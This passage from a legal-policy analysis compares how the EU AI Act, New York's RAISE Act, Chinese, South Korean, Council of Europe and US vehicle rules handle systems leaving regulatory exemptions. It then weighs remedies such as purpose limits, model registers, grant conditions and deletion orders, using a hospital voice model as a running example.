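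The rule protects a type and model of system, not just individual copies. According to a recital to the EU amendment, a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before the deadline may keep selling others of the same design afterwards. A company with a nearly finished recruitment tool therefore has a strong incentive to sell the first copy by November 2027. The following cases show how much depends on the way a system leaves its exemption.

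| Exit | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| An insurer starts using its finished voice system in June 2027 and never changes the design | No |
| The hospital hands over bare weights in June 2027, and the insurer first uses its system in January 2028 | Yes |
| A laboratory uses a system only for research from 2026, and a bank adopts it to score borrowers in 2028 | Yes |
| A company sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and 500 identical copies in 2029 | No |
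| A company first sells a certified sepsis alert in June 2028 | No, because the deadline for medical devices is 2 August 2028 |
| A welfare office starts using a system to assess benefit claims in June 2027 | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |

The answer for the laboratory isn't entirely certain. Article 111(2) protects high-risk systems, and a system whose only purpose was research wasn't one, although the bank could point out that the laboratory had put the system into service before the deadline.

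It is even less clear what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which depends on what the first conformity assessment covered, but a system protected by the transition rule never had that assessment. Replacing the underlying model or adding video analysis would presumably end the protection, and correcting a spelling mistake in the interface wouldn't. It is unclear whether yearly retraining would.

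Legislators had a reasonable case for the rule, since a company can't easily apply requirements to a product it designed before the technical standards existed. But the rule also gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone. If the insurer discovers in 2029 that its voice model performs badly on older callers, a thorough redesign would trigger the full set of duties, but leaving the fault in place would not. The GDPR, equality law and the Act's bans still apply in the meantime, so the agency in Lyon would gain nothing by starting its interview scoring in 2026.

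Public authorities are protected only until 2 August 2030. The welfare office and its supplier therefore have three years to find or replace the missing records, while a private bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system from the same month has no deadline. The deadline depends on whom the provider intended the system for, so a private company using a product made for public authorities may also face it.

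## Ways to write an exemption so that duties return

The AI Act leaves the next provider to notice that an exemption has ended and to rebuild whatever records are missing. Legislators elsewhere have drafted their exemptions differently. Three questions show how well a clause copes when a system leaves exempt work:

- Does the duty return by itself, without anyone having to apply, notify or decide?
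- Can an authority see the exit?
- Can whoever now has the duty still get the missing evidence?

### New York exempts universities

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models, meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its exemption depends on who does the work. The final text from the New York State Senate exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research".

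An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered what happens when the model leaves the university. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, from an owner who kept none of them, would count as a large developer. The final version, which the law firm Wiley dates to 27 March 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), doesn't include this clause, so New York repealed it before it took effect.

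The clause had the merit of naming the responsible party and needing no decision by an official. But a university could easily have avoided it by granting an exclusive licence, keeping a right to use the model in teaching, or putting the weights online.

Under the final text, the duties fall on whoever trained the model or started its training. A company that buys a finished model from a university and runs it unchanged therefore appears to have no duties. The answer is less clear if the company fine-tunes the model. The Act counts the original training run together with later changes that "the developer applies" to an earlier model, but it doesn't settle whether somebody else's original run counts. The New York State Senate's earlier bill text defined distillation, but the final definitions don't mention it, so a buyer that distils the university's model into a smaller one has a stronger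 argument that it has no duties than one that fine-tunes it.

When a university sells a model, the words "to the extent" suggest that it becomes an ordinary developer for that sale, because selling isn't academic research. It would then have to publish a transparency report. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as it does at several of New York's private universities, the heavier duties would apply too. The duties may therefore return to the university while the company that runs the model has none.

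The Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office and renew it whenever a frontier model changes owner. This is a good way to make transfers visible, but it works only for companies already under the law. An exempt university has no statement to renew and does not have to keep records for a buyer. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share computing power, and does not limit that exemption to research.

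The drafting has little practical effect for now, since few universities could afford a model of this size. Evo 2, for example, fell far below the threshold. It will matter more if other states copy the drafting for smaller models.

Miller opposed the earlier bill in *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, arguing in part that New York should support collaboration between universities and industry and protect open-source research. That is a fair concern about some of the bill's duties, but a weak argument against the transfer clause, which put the burden on the buyer and could at most have lowered the price a university received.

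### China exempts what the public can't use

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering a generative service to the public in mainland China. The exemption applies equally to company laboratories and universities. It ends when an organisation first offers such a service to the public, which is easier to date than a change of purpose.

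The authorities can usually see it too. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials inspecting a service can require its provider to explain where the training data came from, how much there was and how people labelled it. A developer that hopes to launch a public chatbot therefore has a reason to keep those records while it is still exempt.

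The weakness is that many harmful uses have no public audience. An employer that uses a generative model internally to summarise job interviews falls outside the Chinese measures because it doesn't offer the model to the public, although China's personal information law regulates automated decisions about people. The EU would treat a very similar use as high-risk. The Chinese assessment also gives a lot of weight to political content, so a medical chatbot that passes may still give poor medical advice.

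### South Korea and a treaty exclude defence

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. If the South Korean army lent a drone system to the police for a football match, the system would no longer be used only for defence, so the Act would automatically apply again.

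Unlike the EU's Recital 24, the clause doesn't name who must then comply. It also gives authorities no way to learn about the loan, and the evidence stays with the army. The word "only" may also make the exemption too narrow. Read literally, it keeps an army's ordinary translation program under the Act because its makers developed it for everyone, whereas the EU exempts that use.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains three exclusions that differ in scope. The treaty doesn't cover matters of national defence at all. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights obligations. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights,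 democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty's condition on research deals with mislabelled experiments better than the AI Act's exemption for purely scientific systems does. An agency that tests a fraud model on real benefit claimants can't claim the research exemption if the test could cause them to lose their benefits. But the treaty binds only states, so a company's duties don't return until a state puts the rule into its own law, and each state has considerable freedom in how it applies the treaty to private companies.

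### The United States caps exempt vehicles

American law bans making or selling a vehicle that doesn't meet federal safety standards, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can permit exceptions. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, needed one because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal.

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission to carry passengers in a demonstration in parts of California and Nevada. It had mostly used this power for imported vehicles, exempting 347 of them between 2016 and 2024. The permission covered a list of individual vehicles and came with 28 conditions, including these:

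- Zoox could not charge fares, and could not sell or transfer a vehicle without permission.
- It could run at most 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a month of reports and met the agency.
- It had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and send a monthly list of lesser events, such as lost connections and very hard braking. It had to keep video of the listed events for at least four months.
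- Any change to the routes or to the way the vehicles operated needed approval first.
- The permission expired on 4 August 2026. Within 15 days of the end, Zoox had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads.

Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption. In March, NHTSA (2026) requested public comments on the application and possible conditions. In its decision, NHTSA (2026) exempted the robotaxi from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028 because it found the vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. As in Utah's prescribing pilot, oversight can loosen in stages, because NHTSA may widen its authorisations as the technology matures.

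The agency can also withdraw the exemption. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, must publish maps of where they operate and must keep its remote operators in the United States.

Zoox was due to start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, after nearly a million free rides in four cities (The Next Web, *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*). By November the Las Vegas service was operating commercially, while San Francisco had only early riders and Miami and Austin were still in testing (Herger 2026, *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta*). In Atlanta, the first rides are for employees, their families and friends, and an early-rider programme is planned for 2027 (CBS News 2026, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still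 to come*). Employee rides have also begun in Santa Monica (Hall 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). Zoox needs state approvals to expand the paid service.

This design does well on all three questions, but what other legislators can learn from it is limited. The waived standards cover parts such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, brakes and glass. No federal standard yet covers the driving software, so the duties that return when the exemption expires would not test how well the car drives. In July, Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, a fault that none of the eight waived standards would have revealed.

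The agency can also change the rules that determine when duties return. Alongside the exemption, it announced a rule that lets vehicles built before an exemption qualify for commercial use, so a demonstration fleet no longer has to leave the road. It is also rewriting the standards, and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. In that case, some of the old duties will never return. The cap of 2,500 vehicles is not much of a constraint yet, since it is about 24 times the size of the fleet that Zoox recalled.

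The third limit is physical control of the system. In its request for permission, Zoox stressed that its vehicles would stay in its "direct control at all times", so it could fix a problem across the whole fleet. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could promise the same, but a laboratory that has published its weights can't, because it doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded.

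| Design | Does the duty return by itself? | Can an authority see the exit? | Can the next user get the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, universities | Probably for the seller, doubtful for the buyer | No | Only if the university kept it and agrees |
| China, no public service | Yes, at the first public offer | Usually, through filing | The provider must be able to explain its data |
| South Korea, defence | Yes | No | Only if the army agrees |
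| Council of Europe treaty | Only through national law | Only through national law | Only through national law |
| US vehicles | Yes, on a fixed date | Yes, vehicle by vehicle | Yes, for driving records |

The American result comes largely from banning the vehicles unless they have permission. Zoox's vehicles become illegal if the company does nothing, whereas a university's model stays exempt by default. To get the American result for AI, a legislator would have to require permission for research that now needs none, which would do more harm than good for most laboratory work. The remedies below try to get some of the same benefits without a general ban.

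### A purpose limit that stays with the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would do away with the exit, at least for changes of purpose. They define purpose limitation in two parts:

- **For models:** people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which somebody collected its training data.
- **For training datasets:** people may train a model on a dataset only if they can prove why somebody originally collected it, and if the training and use of the model follow that purpose.

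The second part relies on what they call backward accountability. Suppose an insurer wants to train a model on recordings it bought from a data broker. It would have to take these steps:

1. Trace the recordings to whoever first collected them, even if they are now anonymous.
2. Establish the purpose at that time, for example from the consent forms.
3. Compare that purpose with the planned model. If they don't match, or the insurer can't prove the purpose, it may not train.
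4. Assess what else the model could do, including uses the insurer doesn't intend.
5. Register the model with an authority if any of those uses is high-risk.

The hospital in the running example collected its recordings for psychiatric research, so the insurer's project would end at the third step. The hospital also could not sell the finished model to the insurer. Anonymising the recordings would not change either result.

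The proposal works much less well for general-purpose models. A language model learns from text written for many different purposes, such as recipes, court judgments and arguments about football. If the developer may state the model's purpose as "answering questions", the limit permits almost anything, including insurance scoring. But if the purpose has to be specific and match the data, nobody could lawfully train the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose registering powerful models to give an authority an overview of them, but registration doesn't settle how to define a model's purpose.

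A more promising reply is to ban certain purposes instead of specifying a single permitted one. The European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records, already does this. It forbids secondary use of the data for credit and insurance contracts and for advertising, as Ruschemeier points out in *AI models*, heise online's interview with both scholars. A similar list could apply to a general-purpose model even though the model has no set purpose. The list would miss harmful uses that nobody foresaw, and Ruschemeier notes that it is unclear how anyone would control anonymised data once a permitted user passes it on.

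Ruschemeier also raises a legal difficulty for the proposal, saying that there is "no constitutional basis for regulating anonymized data" as such, because one can't generally derive harm from it. The dataset rule comes close to regulating anonymized data as such, but it may survive because the duty begins only when somebody trains a model, which is easier to connect to a risk than possessing a file.

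The two scholars are also less strict than their definitions suggest, because elsewhere in the paper they allow "compatible" purposes. Yet they criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because companies apply it to themselves. Without an outside judge of compatibility, an insurer could argue that setting premiums based on illness is compatible with studying illness.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would do the most harm to open science. If a model has a possible high-risk use, its developers would have to wait for the authority's decision before releasing the weights. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule limits what people do with a published model and doesn't stop anyone publishing, but that is true only of low-risk models. Instead of allowing release, the authority could require hosted access, in which outsiders send questions to the model on the developer's servers. Somebody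 then has to pay for the servers, and other scientists can't examine the model's internals or adapt it. Investigators would also lose the most reliable test of a model's descent, which needs the weights. Academics who already find the EU's research exemption too narrow for publication would have good reason to object.

The proposal leaves research use alone, and patients may be more willing to donate recordings if they know an insurer can't buy the resulting model. The case for it is therefore good for models trained on records that people gave for a purpose set by a consent form, but poor for models trained on the open web.

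Mühlhoff also wants purpose-bound licences for open data. The licence audits suggest that these would work poorly without another check, since most non-commercial terms on datasets were not carried over to the models.

### Registers of exempt models

With a register, an authority would know which models are exempt before they move into civilian use. American vehicle regulators effectively have one, because each permission lists individual vehicles and the holder reports every year on what became of them. A comparable entry for a model could be short, listing the exemption, the date of training, the data sources, a contact person and a digital fingerprint of the weights.

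The obvious objection is the number of entries. If only 1% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied needed one, an authority would have 18,600 to maintain, most of them for student projects and minor variations. Researchers would fill in forms that nobody reads. A fingerprint also stops matching as soon as somebody fine-tunes the model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier meet part of this objection by requiring registration only for models with a possible high-risk use. However, they would leave the first assessment to the developers, who can avoid registration by failing to think of such a use. Developers could easily recognise the risk in a voice model that detects depression, but they may not see it in a model that predicts sleep quality from typing speed until an employer becomes interested in using it.

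Registering models only when they are transferred would require fewer entries. A laboratory would file nothing while a model stays in-house, and one page when it sells the model, publishes it or lends it to someone outside research. For example, New York requires large developers to renew their statements when a model changes owner. Waiting until the transfer gives up early warning, but researchers would file when they are already signing a contract or writing a model card.

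Defence ministries would object that even a list of models reveals what they are working on. A confidential register, open to a few officials with security clearance, would meet most of that concern. But it would do little for a city council that wants to know where its software came from, unless the officials could at least confirm that a product was derived from a military model. No register helps with a leak, such as that of LLaMA in 2023, because people who leak model weights don't register them.

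### Conditions on public money

Governments can attach duties to a grant without passing an AI law. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an American university that wants to keep the rights to an invention made with federal money has to report it to the funding agency, which can ask how the university is using it. The EU's Horizon Europe programme can reserve a right to object when a grant holder wants to transfer results or grant an exclusive licence to a company outside the EU and its partner countries. Funders can therefore already track research results that pass to companies. They do this to get value from public money and to protect European industry, but they could also ask for safety records.

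A useful condition would require the research team to keep a dated record of its data, tests and known failures, and to tell the funder before the model goes to anyone outside the project. The team would have to make the recipient promise to keep the record and pass it on with the model. In the European Defence Fund, this would also give someone a reason to notice when a company turns project results into a civilian product.

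Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier go further and argue that publicly funded models and their data should be protected against commercial reuse at the expense of vulnerable groups. A funder could make this a grant condition, but it would have to define which groups are vulnerable and what counts as reuse at their expense. The condition could also conflict with EU policy, which actively encourages spill-over from defence work into civilian products, whereas a duty to keep records does not.

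The main drawback of grant conditions is that they don't apply to companies that pay for their own research, and such companies train most of the largest models. A company could also avoid the conditions by rebuilding a published method with private money, as the makers of Chai-1 did with AlphaFold 3. The conditions would burden small teams most, since a three-person laboratory, unlike a large university, has no grants office.

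The burden is still modest compared with reconstructing the records later. A researcher can note a dataset's source in minutes on the day it arrives, but a company looking for it three years later may not find it. Open publication does break the chain of promises, because people can download the weights without signing anything, but the developer can publish the record with the weights, and the record is what the next provider needs.

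### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as data. In its first such case, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected Facebook profiles through a personality quiz, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used them to target American voters. In 2019 the FTC ordered the firm, which had filed for bankruptcy the year before, to delete the data and any algorithm derived from it.

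Later orders applied to companies still in business. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, to delete its images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

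Deletion orders take away what the company gained, which a small fine doesn't. They also give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that can prove which of its models used the forbidden data loses only those, while one that can't may lose everything it trained in the period. The European Data Protection Board's view is that EU authorities can also order a model to be deleted if its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

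Deletion can be far out of proportion to the problem. LAION's cleanup removed only about one link in 2.6 million. Deleting every model trained on the old version would have destroyed a large body of research, including work by people who had no way of knowing about the links. An authority can avoid this by considering how much the bad data contributed and whether the developer knew about it, and by ordering retraining instead where that is enough. The FTC's cases were easier because the company that misused the data had also built the models.

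The other objection is harder to answer, because deletion orders come late and reach only the copies that the authority can find. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already moved to a newer model trained without the disputed photographs. Deletion orders also require that someone has broken a rule. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has little power over non-profit bodies such as most universities. If a hospital lawfully gives anonymous recordings to an insurer, nobody has committed an unfair or deceptive practice, so the FTC has no grounds to order deletion.

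### The voice model under each remedy

The hospital's voice model could reach civilian users by several routes, and no remedy covers them all.

| Route | Purpose limit | Register | Grant condition | Deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sells the weights to an insurer | Forbids it | Shows the sale, if the hospital files | Gives notice and passes on the records | Unavailable if the sale was lawful |
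| Hospital publishes the weights | Binds every user, on paper | Shows the release but not the users | Gets the records published | Can't reach every copy |
| Insurer trains its own model on the recordings | Forbids it | Shows the new model, if the insurer files | Helps if the terms came with the data | Possible if somebody misused personal data |
| Recruiter secretly runs the model | Adds a second ban to the existing one | No help | No help | Possible after discovery |
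| Researcher takes the technique to a start-up | Applies only to the start-up's own data | No help until the start-up trains a model | May require an invention report | No help |

Only the purpose limit would stop the hospital's sale. Among the remedies that leave the insurer with usable evidence, the grant condition is the least burdensome for this sale.
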